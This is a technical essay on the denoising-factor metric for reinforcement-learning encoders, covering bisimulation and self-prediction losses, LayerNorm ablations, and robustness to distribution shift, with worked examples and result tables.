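1. Run the agent in the evaluation environment and store its observations together with their true states. These observations are the anchors.
2. For each anchor, make 16 positive examples by keeping the state and redrawing the noise. In a projection test, multiply each result by the same matrix A as in training.
3. For each anchor, draw 16 negative examples at random from the agent's observations.
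4. Pass everything through the encoder and measure the Euclidean distance from each anchor's representation to those of its examples.
5. Average the distances over all anchors to get Pos and Neg, then compute DF.

One walker episode contains 500 decisions, so it yields up to 8,000 pairs of each kind. Luo and colleagues repeat the measurement throughout training, which gives DF a learning curve like the one for return.

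For a plain distractor test, step 2 only requires replacing the last 32 of the walker's 56 numbers. Images take more work because the agent receives three frames at once, and the tester has to redraw the background in all three. With a video background, Luo and colleagues choose the new frame uniformly from the whole loop. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so using them would make Pos too small.

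When the background is clean, or is a still image that never changes between training and testing, there is nothing to redraw. Every positive example is then identical to its anchor, so any encoder whose output varies at all gets a DF of 1, whether or not it filters anything out.

In their slides, Luo and colleagues describe the negative examples as "any randomly sampled observations", so both observations in a negative pair can show the same posture. When a walker spends most of an episode lying still, many negative pairs differ in little except noise.

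### The score of an encoder that filters nothing

DF depends on the noise level even when the encoder does not change. Consider an encoder that passes its input through untouched, with n = 24 independent state numbers of variance 1 and m = 32 noise channels. Two draws of one noise channel differ by a number with variance 2σ², and two independent values of a state number differ by one with variance 2. The typical distances are therefore

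Pos ≈ √(2mσ²) and Neg ≈ √(2(n + mσ²)).

At σ = 1, Pos is 8 and Neg is about 10.6, so DF is 2.6/18.6, or 0.14. The table gives DF at all five noise levels for this encoder and for a second one, which copies the state and divides every noise channel by 100.

| σ | Pos, pass-through | Neg, pass-through | DF, pass-through | DF, noise shrunk a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 0.63 | 0.995 |
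| 1 | 8 | 10.6 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 16 | 17.4 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 32 | 32.7 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 64 | 64.4 | 0.003 | 0.83 |

At σ = 0.2, an encoder that filters out no noise still has a DF of 0.63, which could be mistaken for moderate filtering. At σ = 8, an encoder that removes 99% of the noise's amplitude scores only 0.83. If that encoder's DF fell from 0.995 to 0.83 over a sweep of σ, its filtering would seem to have worsened, even though it removed the same 99% throughout.

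The same DF can likewise reflect very different amounts of denoising at different noise levels. To score 0.8, an encoder has to shrink the noise relative to the state about twofold at σ = 0.2, but about 83-fold at σ = 8. DF values from different noise levels should therefore always appear beside the score of an encoder that has learned nothing.

The number of noise channels has a similar effect. At σ = 1, the pass-through score is about 0.60 with 2 channels, 0.23 with 16, 0.08 with 64 and 0.04 with 128. The score also depends on the robot. With 32 channels at σ = 1, it is about 0.04 for a cart-pole with five readings and about 0.30 for a quadruped with 78. An average DF over 20 tasks therefore mixes different baselines.

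These values assume that each reading has variance 1, which isn't true of real readings. If the walker's nine velocities each had a standard deviation of 5, the pass-through score at σ = 1 would be about 0.48 instead of 0.14. The best baseline is therefore the DF of a copy of the network with its initial random weights, measured on the trained agent's anchors. Using the same anchors matters because an untrained agent visits different states, which alone could change the score.

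### DF in the noise sweeps

Luo and colleagues report DF only in plots. In the tests that add noise channels alongside the readings, SimSR has the best DF and the best return. DF also stays fairly steady for the methods with good returns as σ or the number of noise channels increases.

A steady DF is a stronger result than it looks, because the baseline pass-through score falls from 0.63 to 0.003 over the σ sweep. To keep its DF constant, an encoder must suppress the noise about 40 times as strongly at the highest level as at the lowest. The required suppression varies less over the channel sweep, where keeping a DF of 0.8 takes less than a threefold reduction in noise with 2 channels and about a twentyfold reduction with 128.

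In Luo and colleagues' plots of the random-projection tests, the DF axis is marked from 0.45 to 0.75, which suggests that even the lowest averages are far above 0.003. A Gaussian matrix with mean-0 entries stretches positive and negative differences equally on average, so the pass-through baseline is about the same as without projection. If the axis covers all the averages, the encoders filtered out most of the noise at σ = 8 while the agents' returns fell.

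Such a gap is possible because returns depend on how much filtering the task needs. If an encoder scores 0.6 at σ = 8, redrawing the noise moves the representation a quarter as far as switching to a random observation does. That may be harmless for a pole near upright but too much for a hopper that must place its foot precisely.

### High returns with a low DF

The boundary between the encoder and the rest of the network is somewhat arbitrary. If an encoder passes the noise on but the actor's first layer gives it zero weight, the agent would walk perfectly despite a low DF, because the filtering happens one layer after the encoder output, where the DF is measured.

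Noise can even affect an agent's actions without reducing its reward. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which two actions are equally good in a given state, and an optimal policy picks between them depending on the noise. The agent's encoder must let some noise through for this to happen, so the agent's DF is below 1 even though its return is optimal. They use this case to show that the metric behind DBC and DBC-normed, a version of the bisimulation metric that compares states only under the agent's current policy, need not filter noise even when that policy is optimal. Under this metric, positive pairs are guaranteed to have a distance of 0 if the policy already ignores the noise, but the metric was supposed to help the agent learn to ignore it.

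An agent can therefore have both a low DF and a high return without being fragile. When it does, the next step is to check whether noise reaches the actions.

### A perfect score for one reading

An encoder that outputs only the walker's torso height and discards the other 23 readings has a DF of 1. Redrawing the noise does not change the height, so Pos is 0, and different postures usually have different heights, so Neg is positive. But an agent cannot determine from height alone which leg is in front or whether the walker is tipping over.

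Luo and colleagues describe DF as a measure of how well an encoder filters irrelevant details "while retaining essential information", but the formula is a very weak test of retention because it requires only that some information about the state survives. Under their stricter definition of perfect denoising, any two different states must have different representations. The height encoder doesn't meet this definition when two postures share a height, but DF hides these failures by averaging over pairs of states.

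DF can also rise even if the encoder removes no noise. If the pass-through encoder multiplies one of its 24 state numbers by ten, Neg grows while Pos stays the same, and DF at σ = 1 rises from 0.14 to about 0.35. Multiplying the entire representation by ten leaves DF unchanged because the factor cancels. This helps when comparing methods whose representations differ in scale, but it also means DF can't be used to detect an encoder whose outputs have nearly collapsed into a tiny range. If the output is constant, Pos and Neg are both 0 and DF is undefined.

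Publishing Pos and Neg next to DF would reveal a collapse, because both values would then be close to 0. It would also help explain a change in DF between two checkpoints. A falling Pos with a stable Neg suggests better filtering, while a rising Neg may only mean that the agent has started to visit more varied states.

### No ceiling of 1 under sensor noise

DF can reach its maximum of 1 only with an oracle encoder, which sensor noise makes impossible. An encoder could make Pos exactly 0 only by giving every observation the same output, and its DF would then be undefined.

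For a single reading with variance 1 and a sensor error of σ = 0.1, passing the reading on unchanged gives Pos/Neg = 0.1/√1.01 and a DF of about 0.82, which no rescaling can improve. An encoder that reports only whether the reading is positive or negative discards nearly all the detail but scores slightly higher, at about 0.84, because two noisy copies of the same reading seldom fall on different sides of zero.

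So a DF of 0.82 under sensor noise may come from an encoder that has preserved all the information available to it. The DF of a good filter's state estimate is a fairer reference than 1. If the agent has memory, the tester must also redraw the errors in its earlier readings, because redrawing only the latest error would make an agent that averages over time look more stable than it is.

### MICo and the choice of distance

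MICo has a relatively low DF when Luo and colleagues train a separate encoder on its metric alone. In their paper, they call this consistent with the theory, since MICo's distance from a state to itself can be nonzero. In their blog post, they say this property causes the low DF.

MICo can give a state a nonzero distance from itself because it draws the two futures being compared independently. Suppose a state earns no reward and leads with equal probability to A, which earns 1, or B, which earns 0, and the episode then ends. The bisimulation metric matches A with A and B with B, so the state's distance from itself is 0. Under MICo, the two futures differ half the time, so with a discount of 0.99 the distance is about 0.5. The walker's physics is deterministic, but SAC samples its actions, so the same posture can still lead to different futures.

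This does not fully explain the low DF, because Luo and colleagues computed DF with Euclidean distance for every method, and the Euclidean distance from a representation to itself is always 0, even when its MICo distance to itself is not. MICo's distance adds the average squared length of the two representations to 0.1 times the angle between them. The lengths can make the distance from a representation to itself nonzero without separating two noisy views of the same posture. The small weight on the angle may also contribute to the low DF, since it means training does little to align the representations of those views.

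MICo's own distance would have been a worse choice for the measurement because it can be positive between identical representations. Suppose an encoder removes all noise, its representations have an average squared length of 1, and the representations of independent observations are at right angles on average. Pos is then 1 and Neg is about 1.16, so the DF is only 0.07 instead of the oracle's 1, which requires a Pos of 0.

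The choice of distance also matters for SimSR. Its representations all have length 1, so its cosine distance equals half the squared Euclidean distance. A Euclidean DF of 0.5 corresponds to a distance ratio of 1/3, which squaring turns into 1/9, so the same encoder would score roughly 0.8 by SimSR's own distance. DF scores that use different distances are not comparable, so a paper that reports DF has to name the distance.

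### DF depends on where the agent goes

Luo and colleagues take the anchors from the agent's own episodes, because an agent has no reason to filter noise in states it never visits. As a result, two agents' scores are computed on different states. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy that often revisits similar states under varying noise can "significantly inflate" its DF.

For a fixed encoder, the simple model above gives the opposite result. If the agent stays within a narrower range of states, negative pairs move closer together while positive pairs stay the same distance apart. Halving the standard deviation of all 24 state numbers lowers the pass-through score at σ = 1 from 0.14 to 0.04. With the noise shrunk a hundredfold, the same halving lowers the score at σ = 8 from 0.83 to 0.69.

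The warning makes sense if revisiting states also changes what the encoder learns. When an agent encounters the same few postures thousands of times, each time with new noise, its encoder gets a lot of training in filtering noise from the states that will later serve as anchors. This lowers Pos, so whether DF rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

Cart-pole balancing shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose two agents use the same encoder, which copies five readings and shrinks 32 channels of σ = 1 noise a hundredfold. One agent lets the pole swing about, so its readings have a standard deviation of 1 and its DF is about 0.95. The other is a better controller and holds the pole nearly still, but this reduces the standard deviation of its readings to 0.1 and its DF to about 0.59.

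To rank encoders, a tester should therefore compute all their scores on one shared set of observations, such as a mixture of episodes from every agent in the comparison. The report should also give each encoder's score on its own agent's episodes, since an encoder may do badly on the shared set only because it has never seen most of those states. In some experiments, Luo and colleagues avoid this difference in data by training separate encoders on data from the same kind of SAC agent.

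### Predicting the state from the representation

The most useful measurement to report alongside DF comes from a probe, a small model trained to predict the true state from the representation. The tester freezes the encoder, fits a regression on some evaluation episodes, and measures how much of each reading's variance the regression explains on other episodes. The tester can also fit a second probe to predict the noise. The table shows the results an ideal linear probe would get in the simple model, with 32 channels at σ = 1.

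| Encoder | DF | State variance recovered | Noise variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies state and noise | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| copies state, shrinks noise a hundredfold | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| keeps one state number | 1 | 4% | 0% |
| keeps only the noise | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| oracle | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The encoder that keeps a single reading gets a perfect DF but a poor probe score. The first two rows have identical probe scores, because a regression can amplify a faint signal by any amount, but their DFs differ. Only the oracle does well in all three columns.

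A linear probe misses information that the encoder stores in a nonlinear form, while a large neural network may extract details that the actor can't use. Real readings are also correlated. Torso height, for example, carries some information about the joint angles, so an encoder that kept only the height would recover more than 4%. An agent may also discard readings that the task doesn't need, so a low average could mean that the encoder dropped something essential or only that it dropped a few of these. The tester should therefore look at the result for each reading.

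Neither measure shows whether noise affects behaviour. To test that, the tester can apply the DF formula to the actor's mean action for each observation instead of the encoder's output. If redrawing the noise barely changes the motor commands, any noise left in the representation does little harm at that moment. This version also accounts for filtering done by the actor, though it would still penalize a policy that uses noise to choose between equally good actions.

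### Reading a t-SNE plot

Before DF, the usual evidence that an encoder filters out noise was a plot of its representations. The papers that introduced DBC, RAP and SimSR made these plots with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. If observations of the same posture with different backgrounds are plotted close together, the encoder appears to filter out the background.

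Luo and colleagues object that such results may not be statistically significant, since a plot shows a limited sample of observations from one trained agent and the reader judges it by eye. The plotting method also distorts the distances of interest because it preserves only neighbourhoods. The gap between two clusters in the plot is therefore a poor guide to the gap between them in the representation, and another random start or neighbourhood size can change the layout. DF uses the original distances and averages over many pairs, which makes it possible to compare seeds and calculate an uncertainty interval.

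A single average can still obscure differences between states that a plot would show. For example, an encoder might filter noise well while the walker is upright but badly after it falls, because it was trained on fewer fallen states. The tester can check this without t-SNE by computing the mean positive distance for each anchor and plotting it against torso height.

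## Finding what produced a good score

In the tests with noise inputs alongside the readings, SimSR (short for "simple distance-based state representation") had the best return and the best denoising factor (DF). It differs from plain SAC in having a metric loss, a self-prediction loss and a rule that gives every representation length 1. The final scores measure only the combined effect of these three differences, so they don't show how much the learned distance contributed.

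RAP had the highest average return in the image tasks. Luo and colleagues kept the settings from its published code and point out that one of them almost disables its metric learning. RAP's distance has the same form as MICo's, but its weight on the angle between representations is 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.1 for MICo. RAP also uses 100 internal numbers, while most of the other agents use 50. It has half their learning rate and an extra reward model that helps train the encoder. Any of these differences is a more plausible source of RAP's lead than the metric.

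### The two losses and LayerNorm

A metric loss trains the encoder φ so that the distance between two representations matches a target. The algorithm draws two records from the store, with observations x₁ and x₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, and computes

metric loss = [d(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) − (|r₁ − r₂| + γD)]²

Here d is the distance between the two representations, D is the distance between the next representations, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the representations are 5 apart, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, and the next representations are 4 apart. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.46, so the update moves the two representations slightly closer together.

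The agents obtain D in different ways. MICo encodes the next observations from the store, while SimSR samples next representations from a learned model. DBC's model predicts a bell curve for each internal number, and DBC compares the means and standard deviations of the two curves. MICo, RAP and SimSR replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less.

The self-prediction loss uses a single record:

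self-prediction loss = −log P(φ̄(x′) | φ(x), a)

P is a learned model that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The target comes from φ̄, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. No gradient flows through this copy, so the encoder can't lower the loss directly by making its target easier. DeepMDP adds a reward-prediction loss, which is the squared error of the predicted reward.

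Self-prediction can filter out independent noise because the noise in x carries no information about x′. Any noise that gets into φ(x) makes the prediction less accurate, so training tends to suppress it and keep the readings that help predict the next posture.

The loss also has a useless solution in which the encoder's output is constant and the prediction error is zero, as Tang, Guo and colleagues point out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. In the agents discussed here, the SAC loss discourages this solution, because a critic can't estimate rewards from a constant.

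LayerNorm rescales each representation ψ by its own mean and variance:

LayerNorm(ψ) = g × (ψ − mean(ψ)) / √(var(ψ) + ε) + b

The network learns g and b, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With g = 1 and b = 0, the representation (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and so does (10, 30, 50, 70). LayerNorm therefore removes differences in overall size, but it cannot distinguish noise from state.

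### Adding LayerNorm to all seven agents

In the main sweep on lists of readings, the encoders had no LayerNorm. Luo and colleagues then added it to every agent on six tasks, with 32 noise channels at σ = 8. The table gives the average return over the six tasks, computed from their per-task results.

| Agent | Added to SAC | Without LayerNorm | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | nothing | 435 | 546 |
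| MICo | metric loss | 411 | 516 |
| DeepMDP | self-prediction and reward prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | both predictions and metric loss | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | as DBC, with a limit on size | 520 | 570 |
| RAP | both predictions and its own metric loss | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | self-prediction, metric loss, length 1 | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP has no metric loss, but adding LayerNorm brings its return level with SimSR's. DeepMDP's return rises from 168 to 926 on finger/turn_hard and from 381 to 891 on quadruped/run. SimSR's return barely changes with LayerNorm, probably because SimSR already rescales its representations.

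Most of the improvement of DeepMDP with LayerNorm over SAC comes from combining LayerNorm with the two prediction losses. LayerNorm alone adds 112 points to SAC, and the prediction losses alone subtract 70. If these effects simply added up, an agent with both would score roughly 475, but DeepMDP with LayerNorm scores 790, more than 300 points higher. Testing each change separately would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

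LayerNorm may help by stopping the representations from shrinking towards a constant, which would make self-prediction easy but useless. Luo and colleagues suggest in their slides that LayerNorm may keep representations and gradients at a stable size. They did not test either explanation separately.

Comparing DBC with DeepMDP is the cleanest test of a metric loss in the table, because the two agents have the same prediction losses and type of transition model, and DBC adds a metric loss. With LayerNorm, DBC scores almost 480 points less than DeepMDP. This is evidence against DBC's metric loss at the weight used, 0.5, but a smaller weight might do less harm. A tester can check this by sweeping the weight down to zero, where DBC becomes DeepMDP.

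MICo's metric loss lowers scores much less. MICo scores 24 points below SAC without LayerNorm and 30 below with it. It scores 50 points above SAC over all 20 tasks at the same noise level without LayerNorm, so its metric may help on some tasks. The metric adds about as much computing time as DeepMDP's self-prediction. A model update takes 1.39 times as long as SAC's with MICo and 1.42 times as long with DeepMDP.

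LayerNorm does not help every agent on every task. For example, it lowers SAC's return on walker/run from 635 to 535. It also does not fix every problem in self-predictive agents. *R2R2* (2026) tested TD7, another such agent, with LayerNorm and 20 training updates per environment step. TD7's normalized score was 0.88, lower than with one update per step. Adding a method that reduces redundancy in the representation raised the score to 1.10. Luo and colleagues trained far less intensively, with a replay ratio of 0.2, so their agents may not have had this problem.

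The image encoders had LayerNorm from the start, as in earlier work, which rarely tested its contribution. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the returns of all methods dropped substantially. Part of the success that earlier image-based work credited to a metric may therefore have come from LayerNorm, which every agent used.

### Removing self-prediction from SimSR

SimSR's metric loss uses the transition model that self-prediction trains. Without self-prediction, the model would no longer give meaningful targets, and a drop in return could come from a broken metric. Luo and colleagues therefore removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR whose metric does not need the model. They concluded from the learning curves that self-prediction is crucial to SimSR's success in the noisy tasks.

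DeepMDP with LayerNorm reaches SimSR's level without a metric. However, the ablation has no run that removes the metric loss from SimSR and keeps self-prediction and length-1 scaling, so it doesn't measure how much the metric contributes to SimSR's score.

SimSR almost certainly doesn't learn its target metric accurately, however. Its distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, so it can't exceed 2. The target distance must be at least as large as the difference in expected discounted reward between the two states. In walker/walk, each decision covers two steps, so an upright walker can earn up to 2 per decision. If a fallen walker earns nothing for 20 decisions and then walks perfectly, its discounted reward is about 36 lower than that of a walker that walks perfectly throughout. SimSR can't represent a distance that large, though it might still learn a useful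 ordering of states.

Luo and colleagues tested smaller design choices in DBC-normed, which allows larger distances. With LayerNorm in place, they added the Huber loss and MICo's practice of encoding one observation in the target with a slowly updated network. These changes improved its return only modestly.

### Training a second encoder on the metric loss alone

An agent's DF also depends on the data it collects. The isolated setting removes this influence by separating the encoder under study from the agent that acts:

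1. A SAC agent with LayerNorm learns the task in the usual way. Its own encoder gets no metric loss, and its experience goes into the store.
2. A second encoder learns from the same store, using only the metric loss under study. It has no influence on the agent's actions.
3. If the metric needs a transition model, a separate model learns from the second encoder's output. The tester blocks this model's gradients so that self-prediction cannot shape the encoder.
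4. At each evaluation, the tester computes the second encoder's DF.

Luo and colleagues ran this on the six tasks above. They also trained second encoders on self-prediction alone, on self-prediction with reward prediction, and on the critic's loss.

The metric losses produced some filtering, but self-prediction alone produced more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped little. LayerNorm raised DF substantially for the self-predictive encoders but only modestly for the metric encoders. Luo and colleagues also trained encoders with LayerNorm on self-prediction and a metric loss together, and adding the metric loss generally did not improve DF.

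This is stronger evidence than the table of returns that the metrics add little filtering, because the agent's behaviour can no longer confound the comparison. But it only covers DF, and an encoder can have a high DF even if it has discarded essential readings. Returns cannot show such a loss here because no agent acts on the second encoder. A probe for each reading would show whether the encoder had kept it.

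The metric loss can be low even when the representation has barely improved. *PAMD* (2026), which studies learned distances for image tasks, describes a failure in which the network that computes the distance matches its target while the encoder remains "weakly shaped".

### Why a metric can preserve noise

The exact bisimulation metric does filter noise in theory. It compares two observations under every action and keeps the largest difference:

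d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ [|R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γW(x₁, x₂, a)]

W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing the observations that can follow x₁ with those that can follow x₂. To compute d, one can set all distances to 0 and apply the formula repeatedly until they converge.

Luo and colleagues use this process to prove that two observations of the same state under different noise end up at distance 0. All pairs start at distance 0. These two observations have equal rewards, and W can match their next observations into pairs that also share a state, so their distance stays at 0 in every later round.

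Computing the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC and DBC-normed compare observations only under the agent's current policy. The guarantee does not hold for this version if the policy responds to noise.

The counterexample of Luo and colleagues has two equally good actions. Suppose, for example, that action A earns 0.99 immediately and nothing later, while action B earns nothing immediately and 1 at the next step, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, both are worth 0.99, so a policy is optimal even if it chooses A when the first noise channel is positive and B when it is negative.

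Two observations of this state, one with positive noise and one with negative noise, have immediate rewards that differ by 0.99 and next rewards that differ by 1, so their policy-dependent distance is 0.99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98. Their distance under the exact metric is 0. An encoder that matched the policy-dependent metric perfectly would have to keep the sign of the noise, although the agent could do just as well without it.

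The losses used in practice depart further from the theory. DBC compares single sampled rewards, but the definition compares averages. Suppose a posture earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the action the policy draws. Two observations of this posture have the same average reward, but their sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average, so the loss trains the encoder to represent them differently. RAP corrects for this by subtracting the two reward variances from the mean squared difference, which gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Some of the sampled rewards also come from older policies, while the metric describes the current one.

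Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC departs from its theory in other ways. It uses a different type of Wasserstein distance, measures present and future distances differently, and relies on a learned transition model, so the proofs that a unique metric exists no longer apply. On a cart-pole task with sparse reward, DBC's representations grew uncontrollably, but limiting their size kept training stable.

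Sparse rewards can also cause the opposite problem, where the encoder gives all states the same representation. If every reward so far is 0, the target is 0.99 times the distance between the next states, and an encoder that makes all distances 0 matches it perfectly. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) tries to prevent this collapse by using differences in predicted reward, which can be nonzero even when the actual rewards are all 0.

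### How far the results reach

Luo and colleagues used a single base algorithm, and most of their tasks involve moving a simulated body. They also gave the agents that take lists of readings as input the same key settings as the agents that take images. SimSR and RAP had previously been tested only on images. MICo's own code uses 1,024 hidden units and scales rewards by 0.1, but Luo and colleagues gave it 256 units and unscaled rewards to match the other agents. This makes the comparison more uniform but may put MICo at a disadvantage.

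The LayerNorm table also covers only the strongest noise. At σ = 0.2, over all 20 tasks and without LayerNorm, DeepMDP trailed SAC by only 19 points. The combined benefit of prediction and LayerNorm might be smaller at weak noise, and a tester would need to repeat the ablation there to find out.

Self-prediction may be less useful against noise that persists, such as a moving shadow, because an encoder that tracks the shadow can predict its own future representations well. In the image results, DeepMDP averaged 32 points more than SAC with independent Gaussian noise behind the robot, but 85 points less with colour video. These results fit the explanation but support it only weakly, because the averages rest on five or fewer seeds per task.

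### Later work on metrics and self-prediction

No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared by December 2026. *SAVGO* (2026), for example, cites it for the importance of design choices but does not repeat its tests. An older result is consistent with the study's findings. Luo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues in which a simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC on images with distractions.

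A similar finding comes from zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a representation before it knows which reward to pursue. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that self-prediction alone tends to make the representations of different states too similar. Jajoo and colleagues added a simple penalty that keeps them diverse, and the resulting method matched or beat more complex ones. Their experiments had no noise channels, but the results support the idea that self-prediction needs something to keep the representation from collapsing.

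In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual definition of the metric measures reward differences imprecisely and gives them a fixed weight relative to future differences. They propose an adaptive weight and report good results on the DeepMind Control suite and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. A better metric might therefore provide a benefit that the five in the study by Luo and colleagues did not.

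*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent, VIBES, without using distances. The agent learns to predict rewards and its own next representation. It also trains an adversary to predict that representation from the full history. If the adversary predicts better than the agent, the current representation has lost useful information, and the encoder learns to restore it.

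VIBES averaged 701 on six image tasks with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera, compared with 599 for HRSSM, the best earlier method, and 68 for DBC. HRSSM and DBC are both based on bisimulation, so we can predict very little about an agent's score just from knowing that it uses bisimulation.

Without the adversary, VIBES still averaged 606. That version has no metric loss, only reward prediction and self-prediction with representations scaled to about length 1, so it is much like DeepMDP with normalization. Adding the adversary raised the average by 95 points. These results are similar to those of Luo and colleagues but don't replicate them, because VIBES, unlike SAC, also trains its policy on imagined experience.

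Freed and colleagues also compared VIBES with DreamerV3, an agent that learns by reconstructing its observations. VIBES scored 424 points higher, but only part of that lead came from its new objective. When they gave the VIBES architecture a reconstruction objective instead, it scored 417, which was 140 points above DreamerV3 and 284 below VIBES.

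## What the results show about reliability under distribution shift

Luo and colleagues matched training and test noise in all their experiments on lists of readings, so those results contain no distribution shift. SimSR's return stayed steady from σ = 0.2 to σ = 8, but this does not show how an agent trained at one noise level would perform at another.

A tester who measures returns only at the training noise level could miss a large difference between encoders. Suppose an encoder trained at σ = 0.2 multiplies every noise channel by 0.1. The noise that gets through has a standard deviation of 0.02 per channel, which is probably harmless. If the tester raises σ to 8, that figure becomes 0.8, almost as large as the signal from a reading with variance 1. An encoder with weights of exactly zero on the noise channels would give the same output at both levels, yet the two encoders could earn equal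 returns at σ = 0.2.

### New backgrounds after training

The study's 56 out-of-distribution configurations combine the 14 image tasks with four kinds of background: still images and videos, each in grey and colour. The agent trains with some backgrounds and is tested on unseen ones of the same kind. Gaussian pixel noise is not among the four, so no experiment changes a Gaussian noise distribution after training.

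The shift is also fairly narrow. All the training and test clips carry the label "driving_car" in a public video dataset, and switching to new driving clips is a smaller change than switching to clips of a kitchen or a crowd. Each of the ten parallel test environments plays four or five unseen clips, so an evaluation covers 40 to 50 of the 90 test clips.

All seven agents did badly on new still images, whether grey or coloured. Luo and colleagues point out that a still image lacks the variety of a video over time. In these runs, every training environment shows the same picture throughout. A fixed picture adds a constant to each unit in the network's first layer, and the network can compensate for it elsewhere, so training does little to constrain the weights that connect to the background. An unseen picture changes the constants, and the later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.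 Training with a new still image in each episode would show whether the agents needed motion or only variety.

Colour videos hurt the agents' performance much more than grey videos did. Plain SAC's score dropped little when unseen grey videos replaced the familiar ones. A small drop is stronger evidence of robustness for SAC, which had a fair score on familiar grey videos, than it would be for DBC, which had a poor one. SAC and DeepMDP also remained competitive with the metric-learning agents in the out-of-distribution tests. Earlier papers on behavioural metrics relied heavily on grey video, so Luo and colleagues question whether that setting needs a metric loss.

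Luo and colleagues do not explain why colour is harder. The robot may be easier to find against a grey background because its body supplies the only coloured pixels in the image. An encoder could then rely on colour and ignore unseen grey clips. Repeating the grey-video test with a grey robot would check this.

### Naming the part that changed

A new background and a heavier leg are both distribution shifts, but an agent that copes with one may fail with the other. Wibowo and colleagues classify shifts by the part of the interaction whose rule changes. The table applies their five categories to the walker.

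| What changes | Examples for the walker |
|---|---|
| Starting states | the walker begins on its back; a different still background |
| Observation mechanism | stronger sensor noise; a moved camera; a new projection matrix |
| Transition dynamics | a heavier leg; noise on the motor commands; a different background video |
| Reward mechanism | a target speed of two metres per second instead of one |
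| Policy implementation | a cheaper chip that rounds the network's outputs |

A still background counts as a starting state because the environment fixes it at reset, while a moving background belongs to the dynamics. Noise on the motor commands also belongs to the dynamics, because Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the policy's output before the noise. Policy implementation covers changes in how the hardware turns the network's output into that action.

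Distractor noise is part of the hidden state in the formal model that Luo and colleagues use. Raising its σ after training would therefore change the dynamics and the starting states, but not the observation mechanism. Raising the σ of sensor noise would change the observation mechanism. How a change is classified depends on what the researcher counts as part of the state, as Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge for their own mappings. A report should therefore describe the change as well as name its category.

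Changing the reward can alter an agent's behaviour only during training, because the reward is not an input to the frozen agent. In the HalfCheetah experiments by Gu and colleagues, PPO agents trained with reward noise of σ = 0.10 scored 6812 in a clean test, compared with 5751 for agents trained without it. These scores come from separately trained agents, so they do not measure how one agent responds to a shift.

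Wibowo and colleagues also show that the ranking of agents depends on what changes. They reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that learn from images. In its Adroit tasks, a simulated hand manipulates objects. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the six agents at the benchmark's harder setting. The training scores are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published curves.

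| Agent | Training | New colours | Moving background | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

PIE-G is the best of the three with new colours and moving backgrounds but the worst with a new camera view. Training scores differ by only four points, so they don't predict these differences. Comparing the three within each column is fair, but the table can't show which kind of shift is hardest because the shifts in different columns may not be equally strong.

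Even two changes of the same category, such as those that affect the starting state, can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, an agent called SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 under mild changes in weather and lighting, and 3.3 on new road layouts.

Rankings also vary between types of shift when agents keep learning afterwards. Wibowo and colleagues trained three agents to reach a goal on a grid, changed one component after 250 episodes, and continued training for another 150. Their adaptation score runs from 0 to 1 and combines performance with speed of recovery. When the obstacles began to move, a deep Q-network scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, the Q-network scored 0.53 and PPO scored 0.73. The exact scores are uncertain because each agent had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

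Chen and colleagues tested a larger set of robust learning methods and similarly found that the type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it worked best. Among the online methods, SAC trained under varied physics did best under changed physics, as intended, but it also did best under delays. Combining several shifts hurt performance more than any of them alone, and the strongest online and offline robust agents both fell below half of their normal scores.

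Wibowo and colleagues mapped 11 studies onto their taxonomy, and none of them tested a change in the observation mechanism. The selection is only illustrative. Several of the studies changed the scenery, which a reader could easily mistake for a test of faulty sensors.

### Errors that do not average out

Independent Gaussian noise is a mild model of sensor error because it has no preferred direction and is drawn anew at every step, so an agent with memory can average much of it away. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of noise with a constant offset. They trained a robot hand with 22 joints to fit two objects together, such as a bottle and its cap. The policy had memory and received measured joint angles and camera-based estimates of each part's position. During training, they added fresh Gaussian noise to the position estimates, with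 a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis.

In simulation, Pei and colleagues then raised the noise without retraining. At 3 cm, performance on the bottle and syringe tasks, measured by a reward for bringing the parts into the right relative position, stayed above 60%. They also tested a constant offset on top of the usual 1 cm noise. With large offsets, the policy performed worse on the syringe task than one that had never received position estimates and used only joint angles.

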